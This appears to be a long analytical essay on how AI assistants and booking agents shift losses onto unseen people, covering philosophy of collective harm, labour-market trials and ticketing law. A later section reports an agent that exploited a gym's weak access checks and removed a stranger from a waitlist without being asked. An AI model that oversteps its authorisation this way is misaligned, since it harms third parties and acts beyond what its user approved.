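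If many people use the same agent, their combined requests can use up the slack. Suppose 300 users each have the assistant send the office a request, on top of the usual 750. The total then reaches 1,000 in about 84% of months. The 300 requests together cost the public about $4,200 on average, or $14 each, although one request alone would have cost a fraction of a cent.

Philosophers have disagreed about how to judge one person's part in a collective harm like this. Parfit first proposed that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He withdrew this proposal in *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "we never need to appeal to these effects". Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of such a set. She considers an answer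 from Christopher Kutz, who holds people accountable for what a group does if they intended to do their part in a shared project. That wouldn't cover the 300 users, who share no project and may not know the others exist.

The company that makes the assistant can avoid this dispute by deciding once whether the assistant will send such requests at all. That decision adds either 300 requests or none. Allowing them has an expected cost of about $4,200, whether or not any single user did something wrong.

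### When nobody can feel the difference

The licensing office has an exact threshold, but some harms may not have one. In Parfit's Harmless Torturers case, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and the victim can't notice the difference any single turn makes but is in severe pain by the end. The torturers then change their method, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

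Two assumptions make it hard to explain what these torturers do wrong. The first is that a pain can't get worse unless the person could notice the change. The second is that if no single turn makes the pain worse, all the turns together don't either. These assumptions imply that a thousand unnoticeable turns don't make the pain any worse. Parfit rejects the first assumption because he thinks people can mind a pain slightly more without being able to tell. On that view, each torturer still causes as much suffering as before, but divides it among a thousand victims.

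Parfit imagines a morning when only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. The torturer presses the button once, which makes no noticeable difference to any of them. Parfit is inclined to think that this is wrong, but he admits that many people disagree, because the effect is imperceptible and isn't part of a larger effect that anyone could notice.

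Kagan finds it hard to believe in pain that gets worse without feeling worse, and he argues that the case is impossible. His argument is easiest to see in Nefsky's version, which has one victim and a dial with a thousand tiny steps. At each setting the victim is asked, "Are you in pain?", and the answer is no at the lowest setting and yes at the highest. The answers must therefore differ between two neighboring settings, and Kagan concludes that the victim can feel the difference between those two. If so, some turns of the dial make a noticeable difference, and each torturer has some chance of making one of them.

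But a person on the border between discomfort and pain might say no, and then yes a minute later, without feeling any different. In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky also argued that the harm may have no exact starting point. In her example, if everyone in a village takes one fish too many from a lake, the fish can no longer replenish themselves, but there may be no particular fish whose capture marks the change.

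Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, replies that the best theories of vague words imply that every such case has a threshold. According to one, the epistemic view, there is an exact number of grains at which sand becomes a heap, though nobody can know what it is. According to another, supervaluationism, every acceptable way of making "heap" precise draws the line somewhere, so it is true that there is a line, even though it isn't true of any particular grain that the line is there.

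A threshold of this kind may not be enough for Kagan's argument. The step from "not in pain" to "in pain" might only change which word applies, adding no more suffering than any other step. To calculate the expected harm, we need to know how much worse off the victim becomes, and we can't learn that from a theory of vague words.

The harm to the lake may not depend on an exact threshold. Each fish caught slightly reduces the number of young that the remaining fish can be expected to produce, wherever people draw the line between a healthy population and an unhealthy one. Small losses of time and money also add up without a threshold. Suppose 1,000 agents keep checking a ticket website for their users, and each slows every page load by one millisecond. No visitor could notice a millisecond, but together the agents add a full second, and each causes a thousandth of that delay. How annoying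 the wait is, however, is again a question about feelings, on which Parfit and Kagan would still disagree.

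## Who loses a job when assistants help others apply

An employer who gets 51 applications for one job turns 50 people away, with or without AI. If an assistant's help decided who got the job, one of those 50 would otherwise have been hired. But all 50 get the same rejection or hear nothing, and the employer may never have worked out who came second. Researchers therefore can't identify the losers by asking applicants or employers. They have to infer the losses from hiring totals, or compare whole labor markets in which different numbers of people had help.

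### A letter-writing tool on Freelancer.com

In April 2023 Freelancer.com launched, without notice, the one-click letter writer that Cui and colleagues studied. Only people on plans costing $8.95 a month or more could use it, and employers couldn't see who had it. The researchers examined about 5.8 million applications for 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from three months before the launch to five months after. They compared how results changed for workers with access and for workers without it, which removes any constant difference between the two groups.

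To measure how well a letter fitted a job, the researchers compared its distinctive words with those in the job post. Using the tool raised this score by about 160%. Access to the tool also seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback by 5.2%, from 7.37% to about 7.75%. A callback on this site means a private chat with the employer. The researchers call the callback result suggestive, and it is fragile. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool's launch, and the estimate does not hold under plausible assumptions about how far the two groups would have diverged without the tool.

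After the tool launched, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and job offers vanished. Even among letters written without the tool, the link with callbacks weakened by about 36%, probably because employers could no longer be sure which letters had taken effort. Employers relied more on the site's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews. Its link with callbacks grew by 22%, though its link with offers barely changed. If anyone lost callbacks through this shift, it was probably people who wrote careful letters of their own and had few reviews.

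The share of jobs that ended in a hire did not visibly change, and neither did wages. Cui and colleagues conclude that the tool seems to have changed only how workers divide the gains among themselves. If the total number of hires stayed the same and some people got jobs because of the tool, just as many others must have missed jobs they would otherwise have got.

This is an inference, and parts of it are weak. The rise in callbacks may not be real, and a callback doesn't always lead to a job. The supply of jobs on the site wasn't strictly fixed either. The study's averages imply that employers hired somebody for only a little over a quarter of the jobs, so a better letter could have filled a job that would have stayed empty. A one or two percent rise in hiring would have been hard to detect amid ordinary weekly variation.

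Even a solid estimate of the tool's effect on callbacks would not show the losses to other applicants. Workers with access sent about 85% of the applications. Suppose that employers made exactly as many callbacks as before, and that rivals' improved letters hurt everyone equally. If having the tool raised an application's chance of a callback by 0.38 percentage points, rivals' letters must have lowered every application's chance by 0.32 points. Workers with the tool would then be 0.06 points better off than before the launch, and workers without it 0.32 points worse off. Comparing the two groups would still give 0.38, because both share the 0.32-point loss.

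### When letters stop showing who is good

Employers used to have a reason to trust a tailored letter. According to the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signaling, an effort can be evidence of ability if able people find it easier to make. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this in coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, when bids in the sample ran from $30 to $250. It also predicted that the worker would finish the job successfully. Afterwards, employers would pay much less for a tailored letter, and it no longer predicted success.

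Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before language models, and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Without informative letters, employers have to choose workers by price and profile, and in the model the profile accounts for only about 3% of the differences in ability. More able workers also tend to need higher pay to take a job, so they can't easily compete by asking for less.

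Of every 100 jobs that the top fifth would have won, they now win 81. But a programmer in that group who misses a particular job can't say that her rejection is one of the 19 losses, because with dozens of rivals she would probably have been rejected anyway. She can say only that programmers like her now win fewer jobs. In a real market she might not know that she belongs to the group, since nobody observes ability directly.

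Some of these losses are not matched by anyone else's gain. In the simulation, total hiring falls by 1.5%, so 15 of every 1,000 hires don't happen, and average wages fall by 5%. Employers end up very slightly better off because they pay less for less able workers, but workers as a whole end up worse off.

The people who gain may have had good reason to complain about the old system. The model estimates ability from workers' bids and the effort they put into their letters, so it could rate an excellent programmer who writes English slowly as a poor one. Cui and colleagues found that the tool improved tailoring most for people whose earlier letters were the most generic. Some of them had probably been losing jobs they could have done well. But tailored letters did predict successful work, so the bottom fifth can't all be good workers with bad letters.

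The simulation also models an extreme case. On the real site, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by about half in the months after the launch, and employers could still use reviews. School leavers applying for a first job have no reviews, so real losses among them could be closer to the simulated ones.

### Better résumés for newcomers

An older kind of writing help had a better result. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes an experiment in June and July 2021 with 480,948 people registering on a large online labor market. Half of them, chosen at random, had software that underlined mistakes in their profiles and suggested corrections, but couldn't write a profile for them.

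The researchers followed the 194,700 people who wrote a profile and got the platform's approval. Those with help made 5% fewer errors, and the improvement was larger for people from outside the main English-speaking countries. Those with help didn't send more applications or ask for different wages, but 3.34% of them found work in their first month, compared with 3.09% of those without help, an increase of 8%.

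Their employers were just as satisfied, which Wiles and colleagues take as evidence that clear writing helps employers see what a person can do. On Freelancer.com, by contrast, the tool made it harder to tell applicants apart. The results may differ because correcting the writing in someone's account of their own experience keeps the facts, while a letter generated from the job post mostly repeats what the employer asked for.

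An 8% increase in this experiment means about 240 more people with work. Some of them may have taken jobs that would have stayed empty. Others may have taken jobs from established freelancers or from newcomers without the software. If they took jobs from those newcomers, the 8% partly measures harm to the comparison group. Wiles and colleagues write that their study "cannot speak to crowd-out effects". They expect these effects to be small, because newcomers compete with established workers, and perhaps even welcome if they fall on established workers.

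Spreading 240 lost jobs among 500,000 established freelancers doesn't reduce the number of jobs lost, so a large number of competitors is a poor reason to expect few losers. A better argument is that the loss might be welcome, because a freelancer with 50 good reviews who misses one contract can probably find another soon, while a newcomer can't get a first review without a first job. The established worker then still loses something, but less than the newcomer gains.

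### Why an ordinary trial misses the losers

In an ordinary randomized trial, researchers help a random half of a group and compare the two halves. This works well for testing a vitamin pill, because one person's pill doesn't affect anyone else. It can give badly wrong results when the two halves compete with each other.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town are looking for work, and 200 of them would find it within six months if nobody had help. Researchers give 500 of the 1,000 an assistant. In one scenario, the assistant only changes who gets the jobs. In another, it leads employers to fill 40 jobs that would have stayed empty.

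| | Nobody has help | Half have help, no extra jobs | Half have help, 40 extra jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with help who find work | none to count | 120 of 500 (24%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |
| People without help who find work | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 80 of 500 (16%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Difference between the halves | none to measure | 8 points | 8 points |
| Total who find work | 200 | 200 | 240 |

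An ordinary trial would show an advantage of eight percentage points in both versions, and a careless reader would conclude each time that the assistant had put 40 more people into work. To tell the versions apart, researchers need to know how people without help would have done if nobody had had it. They can find out from similar towns where nobody gets the assistant. If 20% of jobseekers find work there, then people without help, at 16% in the middle column, have lost four points, or 20 jobs.

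This is the idea behind a two-level trial. Researchers first decide at random how many people in each town will get help, and then which people. Comparing people without help across towns reveals the displacement. In the middle column, 420 people without help are out of work, and 400 of them would have been out of work anyway. The other 20 are statistical victims, but the trial could not show which 20 they are.

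### What happened in France and Sweden

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, ran a trial of this kind with human caseworkers. In each of 235 French job-center areas, they randomly set the share of eligible jobseekers offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The jobseekers were under 30, had at least a two-year degree, and had mostly been out of work for six months or more. Those who accepted the offer got a personal caseworker from a private agency and were supposed to meet with them every week.

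Among people who had no job at the start, those offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have stable work after eight months than those in the same areas who weren't offered it. But that second group was 2.1 points less likely to have stable work than people in areas where nobody was offered the program. So most of the apparent benefit was a loss to the comparison group. The offer made people only about 0.4 points more likely to have stable work than if the program hadn't existed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

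The 2.1-point loss is uncertain, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The researchers found it among men but not among women, and could not explain why. It also didn't clearly grow as more people in an area had help, though one would expect it to if help causes displacement. However, eligible graduates made up only about 19% of young jobseekers. Raising the share of these graduates who were offered help from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share among all young jobseekers by less than ten percentage points, and a trial of this size could easily miss the effect of so small a change.

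Only 43% of the jobless graduates offered a place in the program accepted. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 who did, 36 had a stable job after eight months because of the program. For each 1,000 participants, there were about 2,300 other eligible graduates in the same areas, and an estimated 48 of them lacked a stable job because of the program. On these figures, more graduates missed out on a stable job than gained one, but the estimates are uncertain enough that the net effect could be zero. The program may also have displaced less educated jobseekers, whom the trial didn't follow.

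The gap between people with and without an offer had disappeared after 12 months. Most of the people displaced in France seem to have found work later rather than never. The researchers value a job won through the program as a job arriving about four months early, so a displaced graduate would have lost about four months in a stable job. That is a serious loss for someone already short of money, but much smaller than losing a career.

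Displacement was worst in the most competitive job markets, which were areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began. J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary from the researchers' own network of economists, puts the loss there at 7.7 percentage points for people who were not offered assistance.

In a standard model of job search, firms create more vacancies when they can fill them more easily, so one person can search harder without anyone else losing a job. Crépon and colleagues use a model in which each extra worker is worth less to a firm than the one before, so firms create some jobs in response, but not enough for everyone. In a recession, firms already have plenty of applicants, so better applications mainly change who gets hired. The same help from an AI assistant could therefore displace many more people in a recession than in a boom.

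A Swedish program that helped people earlier got a somewhat better result. *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2015 experiment in which 36 of 72 job offices, chosen at random, offered extra caseworker meetings to about half of their newly unemployed clients. People with extra meetings left unemployment at a 4.6% higher rate, and people without them in the same offices at a 3.8% lower rate. If the two groups were equally large, the losses would cancel about four-fifths of the gains.

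The caseworkers pointed people towards suitable vacancies sooner, and those people then reached the vacancies before others did. Cheung and colleagues also checked whether those losses could be explained by caseworkers neglecting everybody else because they were busy with extra meetings, and found no sign of this in how the offices used their resources. An AI assistant that watches job listings for its user would do much the same as the caseworkers did, and faster.

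A model based on the trial predicts that offering the extra meetings to everyone in Sweden would cut the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points despite the displacement, partly because firms would post more vacancies. Cheung and colleagues (2025) write in the published version of the study that the overall assessment depends on where the displacement occurs and how much firms respond.

### When the losers have the same assistant

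*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest of these trials to AI help, which took place in Denmark with about 92,000 people. The researchers added a panel to the website that everyone on unemployment benefits there has to visit each week. One group saw how many vacancies there were in the occupations they had chosen. A second group saw further occupations, which an algorithm suggested based on recent moves by similar workers, and a third group saw both. The share of people who got advice varied at random from region to region.

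Where fewer than half of the jobseekers got advice, people who saw either the vacancy counts or the suggestions worked and earned 8.5 to 9.5% more over the following year than people without advice. The gain disappeared where more than three-quarters got advice.

Unlike in France and Sweden, the losses fell on other recipients of advice rather than on people without it. If anything, people without advice did slightly better where more of the others had it. Job application records suggest this happened because people with similar profiles got similar advice and competed for the same kinds of work, while people without advice faced less competition elsewhere.

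A popular AI assistant could have the same effect. If it tells 5,000 unemployed bookkeepers in a city that payroll work is a promising alternative, and there are 100 payroll vacancies, at least 4,900 will have to look elsewhere. The advice would have been good for them if fewer people had heard it. The marginal loser here is another user of the assistant, so even a company that cared only about its own users would have a reason to count the loss. Altmann and colleagues suggest giving each kind of advice only to the people it helps most. The occupation suggestions, for instance, mainly helped people who had been looking in fields with poor prospects.

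Not every study finds displacement. *Refugee Labor Market Integration at Scale* reports that a German job-search program nearly doubled the rate at which unemployed Ukrainian refugees found jobs, with no detectable harm to unemployed Germans or other immigrants. The refugees may have filled jobs that employers had struggled to fill, or the loss may have been spread too thinly to detect. If a program puts an extra 1,000 people into work while two million others are looking, the others' chances fall by only 0.05 percentage points on average, even if they would otherwise have filled all 1,000 jobs.

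Crépon and colleagues mention two earlier studies that also found little displacement, one of a British program for unemployed young people and the other of an online marketplace. They point out that most earlier work didn't randomize how many people in each market would get help. Places with large programs may differ from places with small ones in other ways, and those differences can hide displacement or be mistaken for it.

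### How to test AI help

A freelance platform could run a two-level trial of an AI assistant fairly cheaply, since it already controls who sees which tools and records who gets hired. It would divide its jobs into separate markets, such as logo design in Spanish or tax advice in Canada. For each market, it would randomly choose whether none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the applicants get the assistant, and then randomly choose which applicants those are.

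The most informative measure would be the hiring rate of applicants without the assistant, compared between markets where some rivals have it and markets where none do. If that rate is lower where rivals have the assistant and total hiring is the same, the assistant is only moving jobs from one person to another. If the rate is the same and total hiring is higher, the assistant is filling jobs that would have stayed empty. Markets where everyone has the assistant matter too, because the job seekers who lost out in Denmark would have gone undetected without regions where nearly everyone had advice.

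The platform would have to follow applicants for about a year to find out whether those who missed a job soon found another. It should also report results separately for newcomers, people with long records and people writing in a second language. Otherwise, an unchanged total could hide a steady transfer of jobs from one group to another.

Applicants in the markets without the assistant could still use a different one, so the trial would measure only the effect of extra help. Employers who hire in several markets would also carry their suspicion of polished letters from one to the next, making the markets without the assistant look more like those with it. The platform could reduce this spillover by choosing markets that share few employers.

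The trial would also need to be large. On Freelancer.com, roughly one application in 200 wins the job. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in that rate, the platform would need about 1.25 million applications in each of the two groups it compares. In practice it would need more, because applications within a market tend to rise and fall together. The platform could run a trial that large, since it received 5.8 million applications in eight months for two kinds of work. A single employer with 4,000 unassisted applicants a year would normally hire about 20 of them. After a 5% fall it would hire one fewer each year, but it could never detect the change in its own records.

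## Who loses a place when an agent makes the booking

An employer may never work out who came second for a job, but a booking website often records who asked for a place and when. Whether that record could identify the person who lost a place to an agent depends on how the agent got it. The agent may have used the site as anyone could, but faster and without stopping, or it may have got around a limit meant to share places out, or removed someone who was ahead of its user.

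### Faster and without rest

In 2026 the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail tested whether an AI bot could wait in an online line for a person. Isaacs reports that the bot made it remarkably easy to get a sought-after booking as soon as one became available. Wind, the McMaster researcher, thinks the experiment matters because it shows how little skill this now takes. Building a booking bot used to require considerable programming expertise, but people can increasingly get one by describing the task to an AI. One newspaper's success doesn't show how common this is, and Wind says good evidence on that is still missing.

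Few travelers seem to let an agent make the final booking. Afar, a travel magazine, cites a survey in which 2% of leisure travelers were willing to let one do so. A November 2026 headline on PhocusWire's *United Airlines News* page sums up travel executives' comments on personal AI assistants as "Big prospects, few bookings". Campsites could be different, since someone who has missed out three summers in a row has more reason to try an agent than someone choosing between flights.

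Agents aren't always fast. When Afar's writer asked Google's Gemini agent for a flight to Cancún, it took 21 minutes to find one, and Meta's agent Muse took three minutes. An agent that slow would miss places that fill as soon as bookings open. It would do better with cancellations, which mostly require repeated checking. Cottage Life's *Are bots to blame for Ontario's disappearing campsites* describes a camper who got a site only after ten days of trying, when she refreshed the page at the right moment. A service called Camp Nab already watches park websites for cancellations and alerts its customers, who then have to book for themselves. An agent could both watch for cancellations and make the booking, even overnight.

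Suppose a park releases 50 campsites at eight o'clock and they are gone by 8:02. If an agent is going to book one, then the evening before, the person who will miss out as a result could be any of several hundred people, depending on whose connection stalls and who oversleeps. By 8:03 it is probably a definite person, and the park's server may have logged that person's request just after the last site went. But the log can't show for certain who it was, because it doesn't record what each camper would have done with a free choice. If the agent took a site by the lake, the camper who wanted it may have taken one by the road or given up.

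Booking a cancelled site leaves less evidence that anyone lost out. Suppose a site comes free at 3:00 and the agent books it at 3:01. Without the agent, the site would still have been listed when someone else checked at 6:40. Instead, that person sees a full campground, as on the previous nine mornings, and has no reason to think a site had opened.

Wind also expects agents to change which people lose. An affordable campground may set its prices partly by what people nearby earn. Agents can search for such places all day on behalf of users anywhere, so residents could be competing with wealthier outsiders who would otherwise never have heard of the campground.

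### Getting round a limit

Many sellers of scarce tickets limit how many each person can buy. In the United States, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, protects these limits. The Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026), filed against a ticket broker, sets out the Act's terms. The Act forbids circumventing a technological control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted rules on purchase limits or the order of buying. It also forbids the sale of tickets obtained that way by anyone who took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it.

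Despite its name, the Act doesn't ban automated buying as such, and it also covers people who get round a control by hand. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss one of the FTC's cases because the law is "Not Just About Bots", according to the headline in Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*. So an agent probably doesn't break this law if it buys two tickets through its user's own account without evading any control. It might if it opens a second account to get past a four-ticket limit, even if all eight tickets are for the user's family.

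The Act covers only public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, which leaves out yoga classes, campsites and most restaurants. New York's legislators passed a bill against unauthorized reselling of restaurant reservations. According to MS NOW, resellers had used bots to reserve tables in bulk and charged $50 to $1,000 for reservations that are normally free. No-shows at New York City restaurants rose from around 5% to as much as 30%, so some diners missed out on tables that nobody used.

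The FTC enforced the BOTS Act only once before President Trump issued an executive order on ticketing in March 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica* (2026). It then brought two cases in 2025, one against the broker Key Investment Group and one against Live Nation and Ticketmaster. The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group used thousands of accounts, some of them fictitious, to buy at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year. For one Taylor Swift concert with a six-ticket limit, it allegedly bought 273 tickets through 49 accounts. The average was below six per account, so checking each account separately might have found nothing wrong. Wind points out that a person can hold 200 places unseen through accounts and servers, though doing so in a physical line would attract attention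 at once.

In July 2026 the FTC settled with another broker, Elite Events, which allegedly bought 86,869 tickets to events where it exceeded the ticket limit and made over $3.5 million by reselling them. The FTC announced a penalty of more than $10.7 million, but the company and its owners can't afford the full amount and will pay only $300,000 unless they turn out to have lied about their finances. The $300,000 comes to about $3.50 a ticket, against a profit of about $40. The order also permanently bars the company and its owners from using multiple accounts to get around ticket limits.

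Elite Events relied heavily on human buyers. Before a Tate McRae concert in Cleveland, one of its owners emailed more than fifty employees and agents telling them to "buy all we can", and the firm got 409 tickets through at least 55 accounts. An AI agent could do much of that work for anyone who asked it to.

McRae's concerts had limits of four to eight tickets per buyer, so at least 401 of the 409 were over the limit. At two tickets each, those 401 would have served about 200 fans. The tour had sold out by February, and the extra tickets would have gone to whoever tried next, not necessarily to the people trying when sales opened in November 2024. Some of those fans probably visited the site and found nothing, and the seller may have a record of their visits. Others heard that the concert had sold out and never looked, so they wouldn't appear in any log.

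The FTC doesn't need to identify any of the injured consumers, because the circumvention itself is illegal. In its complaint, the agency says only that Elite Events injured consumers "who otherwise may have been able to purchase those tickets" at lower prices.

Reselling limits how much these people lose. Suppose a $60 ticket resells for $160. A fan who would pay up to $400 still sees the concert and is $100 worse off. A fan who would pay at most $130 stays home and loses $70, the difference between what the ticket was worth to her and its original price. As long as resale tickets are available, no fan loses more than the $100 markup on this measure. As with the auction, though, the measure understates the loss of someone short of money. Nobody resells places on a children's swimming course, so if a parent's agent gets round a limit of one course per child, another child misses a whole course.

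### A stranger removed from the waiting list

The gym case that ABC News reported in August 2026 involved more direct displacement. It happened in Melbourne (Gupta, 2026, *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*). The user, Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian company, had described the incident himself earlier in the year. He was trying out OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act as an agent, with Anthropic's Claude as the model (The Indian Express, 2026, *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class*). He wanted it to book classes that filled up quickly.

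The agent found that the gym's booking software didn't properly check what each user was allowed to do, and that it could book classes long before booking was supposed to open. Later, Bird was fourth on a waiting list and asked whether he could move up. The agent tested whether it could cancel another member's entry by trying it on the person in first place, and the cancellation went through. Bird, who hadn't asked for this, told the agent to undo it, but it had no way to put the person back.

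Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* describes the stranger as losing a place in the class. In fact the stranger lost first place on the waiting list, and Bird moved only from fourth to third. The difference matters for working out who gained:

| Places that come free | Who gets in if nobody is removed | Who gets in after the removal | Who gains a place |
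|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| One | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Two | 1st and 2nd | 2nd and 3rd | 3rd |
| Three | 1st to 3rd | 2nd to 4th | 4th, the user |
| Four | 1st to 4th | 2nd to 5th | 5th |

If even one person cancels, the removed person misses a place they would have had, unless they notice in time to rejoin the list and enough people cancel to reach the back of it. The user gains only if exactly three people cancel. If there was an 80% chance of at least one cancellation and a 10% chance of exactly three, the agent reduced the stranger's chance of a place by up to 80 percentage points and raised its user's by 10. The rest of the benefit went to other people on the list.

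In this case, the loser was a specific person with a record in the system before the agent acted. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* reports that the agent gave Bird the person's user ID and told him that the person would have to rejoin at the back of the waitlist. Bird didn't know the name, but the gym could presumably have looked it up, apologized and offered a place in the next class. Nobody can do that for the camper who looked at 6:40. Nobody appears to have contacted the gym member, though Bird did have the agent write to the software provider about the flaw.

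The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government agency that advises on cyber security, treated the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an AI system technically achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with what the user meant. It advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a human review and approve what the agents do. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks might not have helped here, because booking a gym class looks low-risk, and it was for Bird but not for the other person. Human review might have helped if the agent had needed approval before trying to cancel a stranger's entry.

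### What bans on agents do

Some sellers have responded by shutting agents out. On November 11, 2026, United Airlines banned third-party AI agents from booking flights on its website and app or through travel agencies. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* reports the airline's two main reasons. Travelers who share their login details with an agent may expose sensitive information, or end up with purchases and account changes they didn't intend. An agent that checks in for a flight could also break federal rules, because passengers themselves must confirm that their bags contain no banned items. Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents* adds that United will honor bookings agents made before the ban and travelers may still use AI to search for flights.

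United may also have commercial reasons. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that the airline doesn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, and wants to avoid the cost of a surge in automated searches. None of these reasons concerns the passenger who misses a seat, although Afar mentions that automated searches can tie up seats other people want.

Delta and Southwest let approved agents help find or book flights, as long as travelers sign in to finish the purchase themselves, Afar reports. Amazon has blocked Muse while Walmart has partnered with it, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. eBay and other retailers have banned third-party shopping agents. Gazetteer SF's *The internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) describes a software engineer who was trying out an AI assistant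 when more than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account. The company took this for a break-in, removed the listings and reset his password.

A ban on booking agents that worked perfectly would return scarce places to the people with the fastest connections and the most free time in the morning. If some people evaded the ban, it could make breaking the rule more rewarding. Suppose 200 people use equally fast agents to compete for 50 campsites, so each has a one-in-four chance. If a ban stops 195 of them, the other five compete against people booking by hand and will probably all get a site. The agents then displace at most five people instead of up to 50, but each user who ignores the ban has a much better chance of getting a site than before.

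Wind expects sites to keep getting better at detecting agents, and agents to keep getting better at passing for people. He also thinks detecting a bot doesn't show whether it is doing anything wrong. He would ask whom the agent is acting for, how much one person or organization is getting, and whether the agent is helping someone use the site or getting around rules meant to give people fair access. A ban on agents treats someone who can't easily use a booking page without help the same as a reseller.

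### Changing how places are shared out

Wind would rather change the rules for allocating places than have everyone buy a better agent. One option is a lottery like the one Hakimov and colleagues propose for appointments at public offices. If 1,000 people want 50 campsites and 200 of them have agents that book faster than any human, those 200 get all 50 sites under a first-come rule. In a lottery with one entry per person, they would get ten on average.

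But agents can also enter more draws than people would bother with. If ten parks each have 50 sites for the same weekend, and the same 1,000 people each enter one draw, spread evenly across the parks, half of them get a site, including 400 of the 800 without agents. If the 200 agents each enter all ten draws while everyone else still enters one, the agents' users win about 357 sites and the other 800 people win about 143. About 28 of the 200 users win nothing, and the rest win about 185 more sites than they can use, which will stand empty unless those users cancel in time. Limiting each person to one entry across all ten parks would prevent this, if the parks can check people's identities.

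Residence rules affect how many of the people who miss out are locals and how many are visitors. Wind suggests reserving a share of places for local people, partly because they put up with the congestion and pollution that visitors bring. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants for 50 sites are residents, an open lottery gives them five sites on average. Reserving 20 sites for residents, and letting those who miss out enter the draw for the other 30, gives them about 22. The same number of people go without, but about 17 more of them are visitors. An agent can't easily get round the rule if the park checks addresses.

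Wind's other suggestion, giving people credit for earlier failed attempts, can change the kind of loss as well as who bears it. The yoga studio has 20 places in a weekly class and 100 people who want to come every week, which makes 1,040 places a year, or 10.4 each. Under a weekly lottery, chance would leave a few people with five classes or fewer and give a few others 16 or more. If the studio instead always admits those who have waited longest, everyone gets ten or eleven. When an agent then signs up its user as the 101st person, each of the others loses about one class every ten years, so the loss is spread among them instead of falling on one person each time the user gets a place.

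An agent could exploit credit by entering its user in draws for classes they don't want, just to collect failures. To prevent this, the studio could count only one failure a week or take credit away from people who turn down a place. The studio also needs a reliable record of each person, because someone with two accounts could collect credit on both. And credit can't help people who have no next chance, such as someone who misses a band's farewell concert or a child who will be too old for the course next summer.

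## Whether a loss counts for less when nobody knows who will bear it

In the example of 1,000 applicants for 50 places, the assistant's help raises its user's chance of getting a place by 20 percentage points and lowers each rival's chance by about 0.02 points. Added together, the losses of the 999 rivals exactly equal the user's gain.

Utilitarians judge acts by their total effect on everyone's well-being, so for them it makes no difference whether anyone can name the loser. The case for giving an anonymous loss less weight comes from philosophers who think adding up gains and losses is sometimes the wrong way to treat people.

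### Comparing complaints one at a time

Steuwer retells an example by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A worker called Jones is suffering extremely painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to free him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, which would upset millions of viewers. With enough viewers, their annoyance might add up to more than Jones's pain. Scanlon thinks we should free him anyway, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as his.

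Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is right if we could justify it to each person by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists test a principle by comparing individuals' complaints one at a time. When a loss is only possible, they must also decide how strong a complaint about it is. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, discounts each person's complaint by how unlikely the loss is, a view known as ex ante contractualism. Each rival's complaint then amounts to a complaint about losing 0.02 points, while the user would have a complaint about being denied 20 points. The user's complaint is much stronger, so on this view the assistant may help.

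Frick's main argument starts with one child. It is in the child's interest to have a vaccine that prevents a serious but non-fatal disease and carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccinating each further child changes nothing for the others. After a hundred million vaccinations, about a hundred children will have died, but vaccinating one more child never became wrong. If we had to give full weight to the complaint of whoever dies, we could not run the program.

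This supports vaccination better than it supports a booking agent. Each child runs the risk for their own benefit, whereas the 999 rivals get nothing in return for their lower chances. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, the philosopher Caspar Hare criticizes theories on which people should sometimes avoid doing what is best in expectation for everyone. When the number of places is fixed, helping one applicant is never best in expectation for everyone, because any chance they gain comes from someone else.

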